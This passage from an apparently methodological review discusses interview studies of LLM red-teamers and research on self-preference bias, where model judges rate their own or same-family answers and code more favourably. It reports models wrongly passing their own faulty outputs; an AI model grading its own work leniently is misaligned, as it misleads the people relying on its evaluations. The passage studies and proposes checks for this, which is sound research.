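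Inie and colleagues compare their list with earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who sorted 78 attack prompts from a website into ten patterns, and find the categories similar. Transcripts may therefore be enough to catalogue what attackers do, but an analyst who wants to know why they do it needs to ask them. That isn't always possible now. Inie and colleagues defined red-teaming as a manual activity, but most of the cases in the later review by Feffer and colleagues were automated. To learn the motives behind an automated attack, an analyst would have to ask whoever wrote the program's instructions.

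Interviews can also reveal which attacks are missing from the transcripts because nobody had the time or permission to try them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, more than half of whom had been doing it for less than a year. They describe companies that resisted the work or were slow to change, and subtle risks to vulnerable users that nobody saw until after release.

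*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Some saw the work as exploration and others as classification, depending on their professional background. The paper argues that people construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and measures, rather than discovering it as a fixed property.

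This view fits the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, which tested the effect of some of those choices. The view is more persuasive for stereotypes or bad emotional advice than for instructions for making ricin. People decide whether to look for such instructions and how to count them, but the poison works however they categorize the instructions.

### When models read text from their own family

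Models often code text that they or a closely related model wrote, which human analysts rarely do. ChatGPT helped code ChatGPT's financial advice, and in Anthropic's tool, Claude answers the questions about Claude conversations. Most evidence on whether this matters comes from studies in which models judge the quality of answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 medical questions, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

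Hiding the authors' names makes little difference. The average gap shrank by only 0.09 places when the researchers revealed them. It stayed about the same when they removed the scoring criteria, and was roughly half as large for simulated conversations between doctors and patients. The study shows that the ranking depends on who the judge is, but it can't show whether models overrate their own work or the others underrate it, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

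*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied a task closer to qualitative coding. Language models judged whether answers met single criteria, many of which a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas or whether code passed a test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

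The code results may not be due to favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing code will probably misunderstand it the same way while checking the code. Either way, the effect is the same for a team that uses the model as a qualitative coder, because the model overlooks its own kind of mistake.

The bias can extend to other models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested older open models from four families, and no judge saw its own answers. Judges still favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, compared with how other judges treated the same answers. They could also predict their own family's text more easily. When the researchers accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that familiarity explains much of it.

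Self-preference isn't universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant family preference for answers from three models, after allowing for human ratings of the same answers. On the medical criteria that Pombal and colleagues used, two Llama models graded their own answers more strictly than those of other models. A team therefore can't rely on a standard correction and has to measure self-preference in the model it uses as a coder.

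Self-preference can distort a comparison between chatbots, just as missing more of one group's objections distorts a comparison between users. If a model coding the transcripts misses more of the harmful advice from a related chatbot than from others, the related chatbot will look safer than an equally harmful one.

Using a coder from a model family that isn't under study avoids this problem. Feffer and colleagues did this in their main experiment, where a Google model judged attacks on Mistral and GLM models. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Since models can make the same mistakes, a team comparing chatbots should also have people label a sample from each one.

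The effect of familiarity on open coding is harder to judge, because none of these studies tested it. Familiarity can help an analyst, as it helped the complaints handler to recognise a "goodwill gesture". But it might also lead a model to leave a related model's apologies uncoded because they are entirely predictable to it. Researchers could check by having models from several families code the same replies, then asking people to review any codes produced only by models from outside the family that wrote the replies. For Claude conversations, Anthropic could run another developer's open model on its own computers, so that no conversation left the company.
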